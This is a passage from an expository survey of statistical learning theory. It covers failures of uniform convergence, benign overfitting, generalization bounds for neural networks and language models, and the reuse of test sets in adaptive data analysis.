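The standard Rademacher bound for linear functions also fails here. The weight vector has length 6√m, or about 190, and each papaya's measurements have length about √32. After dividing by the training score of 36, the bound limits the gap only to about 2 · 6 · √32/36 = 1.9. More data does not lower this figure, because the weight vector's length grows in proportion to √m. By the theorem, describing the learner's output by something other than its length would not give a useful two-sided bound either.

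The classifiers in H_G also can't be learned under every distribution from m examples. Suppose half the market consists of 1,000 papayas with the wrong labels and the other half of ordinary papayas. Some classifier in H_G is right on nearly all of both, with scores of about 28 on the mislabelled fruit. But a learner with 1,000 examples from this market will miss many of the mislabelled papayas, and it can't tell them from ordinary ones. Nagarajan and Kolter argue informally that its error will be at least about 1/16. The single gradient pass still does very well on the distribution it was built for, even though uniform convergence and learning under every distribution both fail.

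### The harmless direction

The classifier in the proof has a very small true risk and a very large empirical risk on S′, which is the opposite of overfitting. One-sided uniform convergence, as in Vapnik's key theorem, bounds only R(h) − R_S(h) and would be enough for a guarantee. Nagarajan and Kolter state that their theorem does not apply to one-sided convergence.

If every classifier in H_G has true risk at most ε, then the one-sided bound R(h) − R_S(h) ≤ ε holds on every sample. But we can know that H_G meets this condition only if we already know that the learner succeeds. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, conclude that it is a matter of viewpoint whether one derives the learner's success from one-sided uniform convergence or the other way round.

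A useful one-sided bound would need a proof that does not assume that the learner succeeds, but the usual proofs control both sides. Nagarajan and Kolter checked this for *PAC-Bayesian* bounds, which concern classifiers drawn at random from a distribution that may depend on the data. Authors usually state these bounds in one-sided form, but one standard method of converting them into bounds for a single classifier still gives values of at least e^(−3/2), about 22%, when ε is close to zero.

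The theorem also concerns a learner without explicit regularisation. Adding a penalty on the length of the weight vector, as in stochastic convex optimisation, might restore uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter leave this possibility open but point out that networks often predict well without any penalty.

### Spheres and digits

To see whether trained networks behave in the same way, Nagarajan and Kolter generated points in 1,000 dimensions, half on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.1 with the same centre. None of the coordinates was pure noise. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units to tell which sphere a point came from, using m training points, with m between 4,096 and 65,536. They stopped training when the network classified 99% of these points correctly by a wide margin. Its error on new points fell roughly as 1/√m.

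They then moved each training point straight to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The new set has the same distribution as the original sample, but the network misclassified all of it, even with about 60,000 points. The network's decision boundary bulged around each training point, far enough to put the nearest point of the other sphere on the wrong side. The proof for the linear classifier applies almost unchanged.

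The effect disappeared when the outer sphere had radius 2. The network then classified both the new points and the moved ones perfectly, so the argument no longer worked. The effect also weakens if the sample is too large for the network. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that the boundary is still irregular in the easier task, but not enough to reach the other sphere. They also sketch an argument, which they call very informal, that a bound would still fail if it had to hold for nearby distributions too.

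Nagarajan and Kolter also tested published bounds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. These bounds include the product of how much each layer can stretch its input, and the distance of the weights from their random starting values. They trained networks on samples of different sizes until the correct digit's score exceeded every other score by at least 10 on 99% of the sample. The table shows the effect of ten times as much data, calculated from their fitted growth rates.

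| Network | Bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, width 1,024, one example per step | multiplied by 4.8 | multiplied by 0.37 |
| The same with 32 examples per step | multiplied by 0.59 | multiplied by 0.36 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | multiplied by 0.86 | multiplied by 0.45 |

In the first case the bounds increase with the sample size, because the weights travel further from their starting values. Using a larger margin in the bounds did not prevent this. For a fixed sample of 16,384 digits, computing each training step from fewer examples raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, although it slightly lowered the test error. Older bounds based on the number of parameters are also very large, but they fall as 1/√m.

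The digit results show only that certain bounds are poor explanations, and the second row shows that the worst behaviour depends on the training procedure. The sphere result is stronger evidence about uniform convergence itself, because the moved points make any two-sided bound fail, but it comes from an artificial task with two very close spheres.

### Replacing the predictor

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) replies that uniform convergence can still bound part of the risk. It replaces the learned predictor with a *surrogate*, a similar predictor that depends less on the sample, and proves uniform convergence for the surrogates. The learned predictor's true risk is then the sum of the surrogate's empirical risk, the gap between the surrogate's true and empirical risks, and the difference in true risk between the learned predictor and the surrogate. Uniform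 convergence has to control only the second of these terms.

One of their examples, slightly changed to avoid ties, shows how this works. Papayas have 41 yes-or-no features, each present with probability 1/2, and are tasty if they have at most 20 of them. The *opposite* of a papaya has exactly the features that the papaya lacks, so it has the other label. Suppose a learner follows the correct rule except that it mislabels the opposite of each papaya in its sample, unless that opposite is also in the sample. After seeing 1,000 papayas, it mislabels at most 1,000 of the roughly two trillion possible combinations of features, so its true error is tiny. Yet a sample made up of the opposites was just as likely to be drawn, and the learner almost certainly mislabels every papaya in it. Its error on that sample is therefore far from its true error, so two-sided uniform convergence fails.

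The surrogate discards the first 20 features of every sampled papaya. For each prediction, it redraws those features at random and predicts what the learner would have predicted from the refilled sample. On average over samples, its true risk equals the learner's. The surrogate can be wrong about a given papaya only if one of the 1,000 refilled papayas is its exact opposite, which has probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or less than 0.1%. Its true risk and its empirical risk on any sample are therefore both below 0.1%, so discarding about half of each papaya's features restores uniform convergence.

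A surrogate must retain enough information about the sample. If it retains none, there is only one possible surrogate and uniform convergence is trivial, but the surrogate's risk is then the learner's average risk, which is what we wanted to bound.

In the problem with a million irrelevant measurements, the obvious surrogate keeps the informative weight and sets all the others to zero. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this classifier and objected that a good bound for it would not explain why the original does well. The surrogate method connects the two classifiers by calculating directly that the irrelevant weights change a new papaya's score by only about 1. This is a valid explanation of the learner's success, but it relies on the direct calculation rather than uniform convergence to explain the surprising part, that the fitted noise does no harm.

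### When fitting noise does no harm

So far the labels contained no errors. Now suppose the newcomer predicts a taste score that is a linear function of the measurements plus random noise of variance σ². Even the best predictor then has a true risk of σ² under the squared loss. When there are more measurements per papaya than training papayas, many linear predictors fit every training score exactly, including the noise. Of these, the *minimum-norm interpolator* has the shortest weight vector, and gradient descent finds it if all weights start at zero.

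Suppose the training set has 1,000 papayas, each with ten informative measurements of variance 1 and a million irrelevant ones of variance one millionth. The irrelevant measurements of any two papayas are nearly orthogonal, so the predictor can use each training papaya's irrelevant measurements to correct its error on that papaya with hardly any effect on the others. These corrections have a combined squared length of about 1,000σ², but on a new papaya they add an error of variance only about 0.001σ². Estimating the ten informative weights from noisy scores adds about 0.01σ². The predictor therefore has zero empirical risk and a true risk of about 1.01σ².

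Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler worked out in 2020 when this happens in general. Choose coordinates that are uncorrelated and list their variances in decreasing order. Let k be the smallest number of leading coordinates to set aside so that the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times m times the largest of them. Let r be the square of the sum of these remaining variances divided by the sum of their squares, which is simply their number if they are all equal. The excess risk due to noise is then of order

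σ²·(k/m + m/r).

In the example k = 10 and r = 1,000,000, so this is 0.011σ². As Negrea and colleagues report the result, the interpolator approaches the best possible risk only if both fractions tend to zero. This condition is also sufficient if the total variance divided by the largest single variance is small compared with m. So there must be few important directions and far more unimportant ones than examples, with the variance spread widely among the unimportant ones.

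Zhou and colleagues calculate how many coordinates any exact fit needs to predict well. Suppose someone knew the true weights and the distribution, and chose the best predictor that fits the sample exactly. With normally distributed measurements and p coordinates, its expected true risk would be σ²·(p − 1)/(p − 1 − m). For m = 1,000 papayas, this is about 2σ² with 2,000 coordinates, 1.1σ² with 11,000 and 1.001σ² with a million. Fitting noise exactly therefore substantially increases the risk unless p is much larger than m, even when other methods do well.

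### Counting only exact fits

Uniform convergence fails in this regression problem too. The natural class contains all weight vectors no longer than the minimum-norm interpolator, whose length in the example is about 31σ if the true weights are small. One vector in this class puts a weight of 30σ on a single informative measurement. Its true risk is about 900σ², and its empirical risk on 1,000 papayas typically differs from this by about 40σ². Zhou and colleagues prove that the largest gap between true and empirical risk in the class grows without limit as m grows, if the total variance of the irrelevant measurements grows more slowly than m.

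Restricting the class to the learner's typical outputs does not help enough. A predictor trained on papayas with their irrelevant measurements reversed corrects the noise in the wrong direction on the original sample. Its errors there are about twice the noise, so its empirical risk is about 4σ², while its true risk is close to σ². The gap is therefore about 3σ², but a bound on this gap would have to approach σ² to show that the interpolator approaches the best possible risk. Zhou and colleagues prove this for many algorithms that fit the data exactly, including one that minimises the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

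Zhou and colleagues then restrict the comparison to predictors with zero empirical risk on the sample, which excludes the reversed predictor. Because the restricted class depends on the sample, convergence over it is weaker than uniform convergence in the usual sense. They point out that the classical bound for the realisable case has the same form, since it concerns only whether some bad hypothesis makes no errors on the sample.

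A predictor in this restricted class can be very bad only if its weight vector is long. Suppose we add t to the minimum-norm interpolator's weight on an informative measurement. To keep the fit exact, we must cancel the effect on all 1,000 sampled papayas through their irrelevant measurements, which adds about 1,000t² to the squared length. If we allow vectors 10% longer than the minimum, their squared length may grow by 21%, or about 210σ². This allows t² to reach about 0.21σ², so the worst true risk is about 1.21σ². Zhou and colleagues prove the general result that the worst true risk among exact fits at most α times as long as the shortest approaches α²σ². An exact fit and a short weight vector together are enough for good predictions here, though neither is enough alone.

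Their proof covers problems much like this example. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend the method to all linear regression with normally distributed measurements. If B is the greatest length allowed, and V is the total variance of the coordinates that remain after setting aside a few important ones, then with high probability every exact fit no longer than B has true risk at most

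(1 + γ)·B²·V/m,

where γ tends to zero under suitable conditions. In the example V = 1 and B² is about 1,000σ², so apart from γ the bound is close to σ². The minimum-norm interpolator therefore approaches the best possible risk under conditions slightly more general than those of 2020. The theorem also covers other ways to measure length, with B²·V replaced by the square of the class's *Gaussian width*, a relative of Rademacher complexity that uses normal variables in place of coin tosses.

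For this purpose the leading factor has to be exactly 1, since a bound of 2σ² could not show that the risk approaches σ². Zhou and colleagues note that an earlier general result of this type had a factor of 200,000·(ln m)³. With its stated constant of 66 and δ = 0.05, the new theorem starts to apply to this example only at about 130,000 papayas. Koehler and colleagues leave open whether a bound this tight holds for data that are not normally distributed.

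### What a bound has to know

Bartlett and Long proved a more general negative result in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020). Any bound of a common type, which depends only on the learned predictor and the sample size, must sometimes be very loose for the minimum-norm interpolator. Koehler and colleagues explain that this does not contradict their own theorem, because the excluded bounds can't use the fact that the predictor fits the sample exactly.

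The regression results do not explain the classifier with a million irrelevant measurements. If we divide its scores by 36, they match the training labels almost exactly, but a new tasty papaya gets a score of about 0.11 instead of 1. The scores for new papayas are therefore poor regression predictions, although their signs are nearly always right.

An explanation based on margins would have to be very precise. If the informative weight is set to zero, the classifier consists only of fitted noise. It still scores about 32 on every training papaya, but it does no better than chance on new ones. Relative to the length of its weight vector, its training score is 94% of the original classifier's, which is itself close to the largest that any classifier can achieve on this sample. A bound that guarantees low risk for large margins would therefore have to distinguish a margin close to the maximum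 from one only 6% smaller.

*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) proves a general result of this kind for certain high-dimensional linear problems. The result covers bounds of the form G/γᵖ that hold for both the given distribution and a related one, where γ is now the margin and p is a fixed whole number. With probability close to 1/2, such a bound stays above a fixed constant even for the classifier with the largest margin.

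Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, describe the 2019 theorem as a strong argument that no method based on uniform convergence is likely to explain why networks predict well. They instead use stability, arguing that training is stable when the gradients of different examples point in similar directions. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, states the result more narrowly, as a failure of uniform convergence bounds in some example settings.

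The theorem shows only that one cannot always explain a learner's success by finding a small enough fixed class that contains its output and proving a two-sided bound for that class. The regression results show that this failure is not limited to one construction, since the same reversal of irrelevant measurements defeats such bounds for a whole family of methods that fit noise. But bounds that cover only predictors that fit the data exactly avoid the problem, at least for regression with normally distributed data. Surrogates also avoid it when a separate calculation can show that the discarded part is harmless.

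Nagarajan and Kolter only conjectured that, for deep networks in ordinary use, training finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities near the training data. The results for spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 fit this conjecture. When the outer radius is 2, the moved points no longer reveal any irregularities, so it remains uncertain how often real tasks resemble the harder case of radii 1 and 1.1.

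## Neural networks: what capacity bounds say about them

A neural network computes its output in layers of *units*. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units, adds a constant and applies a fixed function. This function is usually the *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Fixing the layout and letting the parameters vary gives a hypothesis class, and we can ask what its VC dimension is.

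Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, answered this almost completely. Let d(W, L) be the largest VC dimension of any ReLU network with W parameters in L layers. For some constants c and C,

c·WL·log(W/L) ≤ d(W, L) ≤ C·WL·log W.

Depth can raise the VC dimension because a network can store many labels in the binary digits of a single weight and use later layers to read them off, a trick like the one behind the sine rules. In one construction, a network with 1,322 parameters in 53 layers shatters 10,000 points. If each unit can output only a few fixed values, depth makes no difference, and the VC dimension of a network with W parameters is of order W log W.

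### One network and its training set

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Their network with one hidden layer of 600 units has 471,601 parameters. It mislabels 0.1% of the training images and 1.8% of new ones.

The upper bound of Bartlett and colleagues, with its explicit constants, shows that the VC dimension d of this network is at most 15.3 million. Using that value for d, the optimal sample size, which is of order d/ε², is about 1.5 billion images at ε = 0.1, so the guarantee from 55,000 images is vacuous.

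A sharper upper bound would not help. Dziugaite and Roy point out that the VC dimension of a network is typically at least its number of parameters, which here is 8.6 times the number of images. By the no-free-lunch argument, for every learner given 55,000 images there is a distribution on which its expected error is at least 44%, even though some setting of the weights makes no errors on that distribution. The network's 1.8% error must therefore depend on something about digits or the training procedure that the VC dimension does not measure.

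### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made the same point by experiment. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with labels drawn at random. The table shows the results without explicit regularisation. With the true labels, every network fitted the training set perfectly.

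| Network | Parameters | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

Guessing gives an error of 90%. With the same settings, training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. When only some labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

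On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95% of the random labels. With two common regularisers, it still fitted 91%.

If a bound on the gap between true and empirical risk depends only on the hypothesis class, the number of examples and the images, it has the same value for the true labels as for the random ones. With random labels the gap is about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least that large and guarantees nothing for the true labels. The VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity of the whole class therefore cannot explain generalization on the true labels. Neither can *uniform stability*, which limits the effect of replacing one example in any possible sample, whatever its labels.

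The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the labels or on the particular weights that training found. Chatterjee and Zielinski compare networks with decision trees, which can also memorise random labels. Nobody finds this mysterious, because a tree that fits random labels is larger, and so more complex, than a tree from the same class that fits real ones.

The paper also gives a linear example with six features and four training examples. Each example has one feature of its own, and all four share a sixth feature that agrees with the label. Gradient descent changes the shared weight four times as fast as the others because all four examples push it in the same direction. Training ends with a shared weight of 0.8 and four individual weights of 0.2, so a new example whose label is 1 gets a score of 0.8. Without the shared feature, the same procedure fits the four examples just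 as well but gives the new example a score of 0.

### Small weights and large margins

One way to measure the complexity of the chosen network is by the size of its weights. Take a network with one hidden layer, with output Σ vⱼ·ReLU(wⱼ·x), and suppose that Σ |vⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖ is at most B and that the inputs have length at most s. Such a network is a weighted combination of single units, so its ability to fit random signs is at most B times that of one unit, however many units there are. For a margin γ fixed in advance, the Rademacher bound then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

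R(h) ≤ (fraction of the sample with margin below γ) + 4Bs/(γ√m) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

This covers the network that training produced, but the resulting bounds are weak. With 55,000 images, the middle term is below 1/2 only if Bs/γ is below 29. At the random starting weights of the network with 600 hidden units, Bs is already about 160, so nearly all margins would have to exceed 5.5 even if training never enlarged the weights. Dziugaite and Roy found that state-of-the-art Rademacher bounds for ReLU networks were vacuous for networks trained in the usual way. In the experiments on digits, some norm bounds even grew with the sample size.

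A vacuous bound might still rank networks correctly. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 networks. Some measures looked promising and others failed surprisingly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) looked at the worst cases instead of averages. Each of its 24 measures always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting. *Position* (2025) likewise argues that many such measures are fragile.

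### Randomised networks

In a PAC-Bayesian bound for networks, the program draws new weights from a distribution Q for every prediction. Before seeing the data, someone must fix another distribution P, and the bound charges for the relative entropy KL(Q‖P), which measures how much information it takes to get from P to Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

kl(Rₘ(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ))/(m − 1),

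where Rₘ(Q) and R(Q) are the average empirical and true risks of networks drawn from Q, and kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Dziugaite and Roy centred P on the random starting weights. They then added independent random noise to each trained weight, and adjusted the weights and the amount of noise to minimise the bound. For the network with 600 hidden units, KL(Q‖P) was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, for 471,601 parameters, so most weights can vary widely without raising the error much.

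The right-hand side is then about 0.094. The randomised network mislabels 2.8% of the training images, and the largest true risk compatible with these two numbers is 16.1%. The network's measured test error is about 3.4%. A network with 2.4 million parameters had a true risk bound of 22.3%, although the upper bound on its VC dimension was 187 million.

When the labels were random, KL(Q‖P) rose to 201,131 and the bound became vacuous, as it should. But these guarantees cover the randomised network, not the ordinary one, which has a lower test error (1.8%).

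### Compressed networks

A bound for a single network follows from the weighted union bound behind structural risk minimisation, if we treat each hypothesis in a countable class as a class of its own, with a weight P(h) that we fix in advance. If the loss lies in an interval of length Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every h satisfies

R(h) ≤ Rₘ(h) + Δ·√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that this kind of bound reduces to the textbook bound for finite classes when all hypotheses have equal weight. Compression bounds give a network h more weight P(h) if it fits in a small file. For a file of C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C·ln 2 + 2·ln C.

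The bound is useful only if the file is very small. Stored at 32 bits per parameter, the small Inception network takes up 53 million bits. With 50,000 images, this makes the second term of the bound about 19, and any value above 1 is useless. The term falls to 0.10 only if the file shrinks to about 1,400 bits, which is less than a thousandth of a bit per parameter.

Sanae Lotfi and colleagues came close to this in 2022 by changing how the network trains. They start from random weights and allow only changes of the form Pw, where P is now a fixed random matrix and w is a much shorter vector. A program can regenerate the starting weights and the matrix from a random seed, so the file contains little more than w, stored at low precision. Wilson (2025) reports in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that this guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence,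 for a network with millions of parameters. The guarantee applies to a fixed network, but one that the researchers trained to be compressible.

### Language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Its loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues therefore cap it by mixing the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. With V possible tokens, the loss is then at most log₂(V/α). They treat whole documents as independent examples, because tokens within a document depend on one another.

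They trained GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, in several compressed forms. One form requires the change to each weight matrix to be a product of two thin matrices (low rank), and another uses a random subspace, as before. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token.

| Version of GPT-2 small | Bound, bits per token | Measured loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Low rank and subspace combined | 12.12 | 10.53 |
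| Low rank only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The ordinary model performs far better than the others despite having by far the worst bound. The model with the best bound often produces ungrammatical text, and its bound guarantees an error rate of at most 96.4% in predicting the next token. Larger versions, with up to 849 million parameters, have slightly better bounds in bits per token than the smallest one.

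*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gives bounds for models closer to those in use. It counts tokens instead of documents as data points, using an inequality that allows each token to depend on the ones before it. The data set has 1.2 trillion tokens, so mild compression is enough for a non-vacuous bound. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model, the only compression needed was rounding the weights after training.

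At 2 bits per weight, the square root in the bound is about 0.20. With α = 0.01 and 32,000 possible tokens, Δ is about 22 bits, so the bound exceeds the empirical loss by a little over 4 bits. For comparison, uniform guessing has a loss of 15 bits.

This guarantee covers a model that people can use, but it is narrower. It bounds the expected loss when a new next token is drawn after each context already in the sample, and it does not cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens can follow a typical context, and that an estimate of the bounded quantity correlates strongly with the performance of GPT-2 models on other tasks.

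*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained with the most efficient balance between size and data. The number of parameters per token is then constant, so the earlier bound would not improve with size if each weight always took the same number of bits. The paper's new bound takes the variance of the loss into account. Both this variance and the error from rounding the weights fall as models grow, so the bound on the generalization gap gets smaller.

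The best bounds are therefore no longer vacuous, even for very large models. But the tight bounds for image models apply to specially trained networks, and the bounds for large language models apply to models with rounded weights and to familiar contexts.

### Why no bound is tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) considers bounds that depend only on the class, the sample and the returned hypothesis. It proves that when the sample is small compared with the VC dimension, no such bound can be close to the true risk for every learner and distribution.

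Suppose the class shatters d points, all equally likely, and the true labelling is random. The sample contains n = d/2 examples. One learner happens to be biased towards the true labelling and returns it, so its true risk is 0. Another returns a random labelling that fits the sample and is wrong on about half of the unseen points, so its true risk is at least about 1/4. The bound is computed from the sample and the returned labelling, and this pair has the same distribution in both cases, so the bound must be off by at least about 1/8 in one of them.

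A bound that also takes the learner into account can avoid this problem, but Gastpar and colleagues prove a second limit. Let inputs be lists of integers from 0 to 10, and let each rule multiply the entries by its own coefficients and add up the results modulo 11. Any two rules disagree on 10/11 of all inputs. Suppose a learner with n examples picks a rule from a certain set of 11ⁿ rules whenever one fits the sample, and the set is structured so that usually exactly one does. If the true rule is in this set, the learner usually finds it. If it isn't, the learner usually still finds a rule in the set that fits, and that rule's true risk is 10/11. We can't tell from the sample which case holds. So for every method of estimating this learner's risk, there is a distribution under which the estimate is off by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4.

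A learner that does well on some tasks because of its inductive bias can't have a bound that is tight on all tasks. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes a bound for large networks should state the distributions for which it is meant to be tight, or make suitable assumptions about the learner. They acknowledge that others may not consider it important for a bound to be tight everywhere, and that their theorems don't show that any particular bound is loose for a particular network and data set.

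### Does deep learning need a new theory?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple. Wilson replies that compressed size is such a measure, and that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Wilson argues that a learner can predict well with a very rich class if it has a soft preference for simple members that fit the data, and that it was a mistake to think the class must be restricted.

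Wilson illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 150 and a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ² on its coefficients wⱼ, where γ > 1, so the penalty is heavier on higher powers. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. Structural risk minimisation also favours simplicity, though people usually use it to select a class of moderate size. Wilson also reports that a *Gaussian process*, an older statistical method, reproduces the experiment with partly random labels on CIFAR-10, so neural networks are not the only models that can fit noise and still predict reasonably well.

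The theorems of Gastpar and colleagues are consistent with the bounds that Wilson relies on. A compression bound is valid for every distribution but is tight only when a compressible network fits the data. If a learner always returns the same incompressible rule, and that rule happens to be correct, the rule's true risk is 0 but its compression bound is vacuous. Bounds that favor simple rules are loose in such cases so that they can be useful in others.

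Wilson's reply shows that the random-label experiment does not contradict learning theory, because the countable-hypothesis bound, an old result, separates true labels from random ones. The reply is less convincing as a full account of why networks predict well. A bound of 16% for a randomised network with an error of 3% leaves most of the accuracy unexplained, and the bound for GPT-2 covers a much worse model than the one whose success needs explaining. The countable-hypothesis bound also takes as given that training found a compressible network.

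Researchers disagree about why it does. Chatterjee and Zielinski credit gradient descent, which favours changes that help many examples at once. Wilson cites experiments in which drawing weights at random until the training loss was low gave results competitive with gradient descent. Wilson suggests that simple solutions take up much more of the space of possible weights than bad ones, but calls the stronger tendency of larger networks towards compressible solutions an open question. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, argues more broadly that no single classical framework can explain the success of deep learning, because it depends jointly on the architecture, the training process and the data.

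## Judging a trained model, or choosing between two, from a sample

Someone who only wants to know how well a trained network performs needs none of the bounds for neural networks. The digit classifier with 600 hidden units, whose VC bound was vacuous, mislabels 1.8% of the 10,000 MNIST images held back from training. Once training is over, the network is a single fixed hypothesis, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly. With probability at least 95%, the test error lies within

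√(ln(2/0.05)/(2 · 10,000)) ≈ 0.0136

of the true risk, or about 1.4 percentage points. The network's true risk is therefore at most about 3.2%, provided that nobody used the test images to build or choose it. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives a range of about 1.5% to 2.1%, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, an error rate near 50%.

This calculation depends on neither the richness of the class nor the training method. Sterkenburg notes that practitioners normally check a selected hypothesis this way, on an independent test set.

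### Many models, one test set

Suppose the newcomer has 1,000 models and tests them all on the same 10,000 examples. By the union bound, the 2 inside the logarithm becomes 2,000, and all 1,000 test errors lie within about 2.3 points of the true risks at once. This is uniform convergence over a finite list, and choosing the model with the lowest test error is ERM on that list. That model's true risk is therefore within 4.6 points of the best on the list. With a million models, the 2.3 points would grow only to 3.0.

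The winner's test error is likely to be lower than its true risk. If all 1,000 models have a true risk of 20% and make their mistakes independently, the lowest test error will typically be about 18.7%. Testing the winner on another 10,000 fresh examples removes this bias.

The models can be as complicated as we like, but the list must be fixed before anyone sees a test score.

### When earlier scores guide later models

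Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses, so every model has a true risk of 1/2. A competitor submits 1,000 models, each of which gives every object a random but fixed label, and learns their scores on 10,000 test examples. The competitor then reverses the labels of each model that scored below 50% and submits a majority vote of all 1,000 as the 1,001st model. After the reversals, each model is right on about 50.4% of the test examples. The vote combines these small advantages and scores about 60% on the test examples, but it is still right only half the time on new ones.

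The error of 10 points doesn't contradict the bound of 2.3 points, because the last model was not on a list fixed in advance. The test scores determined which of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible votes it would be, and a union bound over all of them allows a gap of 18.7 points. With k models and N test examples, this attack produces a gap of order √(k/N). *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) gives the same rate for a similar attack by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt. For a list fixed in advance, the bound grows only like √((ln k)/N).

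An honest analyst can make the same mistake. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who has 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and 10,000 measurements of each object, none of them related to the label. The analyst keeps the measurements whose correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and is large enough in both. A classifier built from the 500 strongest then scores over 63% on the test set, although its true accuracy is 50%. The test score is no longer a reliable estimate of accuracy because the analyst, as a precaution, used the test set to check each measurement.

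In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) asked how many averages an analyst can estimate from n examples when the choice of each average can depend on earlier estimates. The table gives the answers for a fixed accuracy, without logarithmic factors.

| Questions | Answers | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | plain sample averages | exponential in n |
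| Adaptive | plain sample averages | at most of order n |
| Adaptive | averages with added noise | of order n² |
| Adaptive | coordinated noise, unlimited computing time | nearly exponential in n |

Noise helps because it hides the individual examples. The method adds enough noise to achieve *differential privacy*, which means that replacing one example changes the probability of any answer only slightly. Anything the analyst computes from the answers has the same property, so the next question can't depend much on the peculiarities of this sample. Ordinary stability was enough for learning convex problems, but several stable steps, each chosen using the results of the previous ones, can form an unstable procedure. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) improved the sample sizes and extended the method to other statistics. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient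 method can answer many more than n² adaptive questions in general.

The 2015 paper also gives a method, called *Thresholdout*, that draws less on the test set. It compares a model's average on the training set with its average on the test set. If the two are close, it reports the training average, and otherwise it reports the test average with noise added. Only overfitting uses up the test set, so the analyst can ask exponentially many questions as long as the two averages differ noticeably on only a few of them. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout correctly reported an accuracy near 50%. When 20 of the measurements did carry some information, the analyst still found a good classifier. Dwork and colleagues used less noise in these simulations than their proof requires.

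### What fresh test sets showed

In 2014 Dwork and colleagues saw clear evidence of such overfitting in competitions run by the company Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly submit models to be scored on one test set and the organisers use another for the final ranking. But *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that a later study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions found little sign of it.

Researchers had reused the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet image collections for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) published the best-known check, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They repeated the original procedures to collect 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy was lower on the new images by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet, far more than the sampling error of about one point.

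Two explanations remained: the models had adapted to the old test images, or the new images came from a slightly different distribution. Adaptation should have hurt the latest models most, because they came after years of tuning on those images. But the best CIFAR-10 model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The best model's lead grew from 12.8 points to 22.4. The order of the models hardly changed on either collection. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered almost exactly the original ImageNet accuracies.

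This is good evidence against overfitting that increased from one generation of models to the next. It is weaker evidence against a small bias that all the models shared, because such a bias would not change their ranking.

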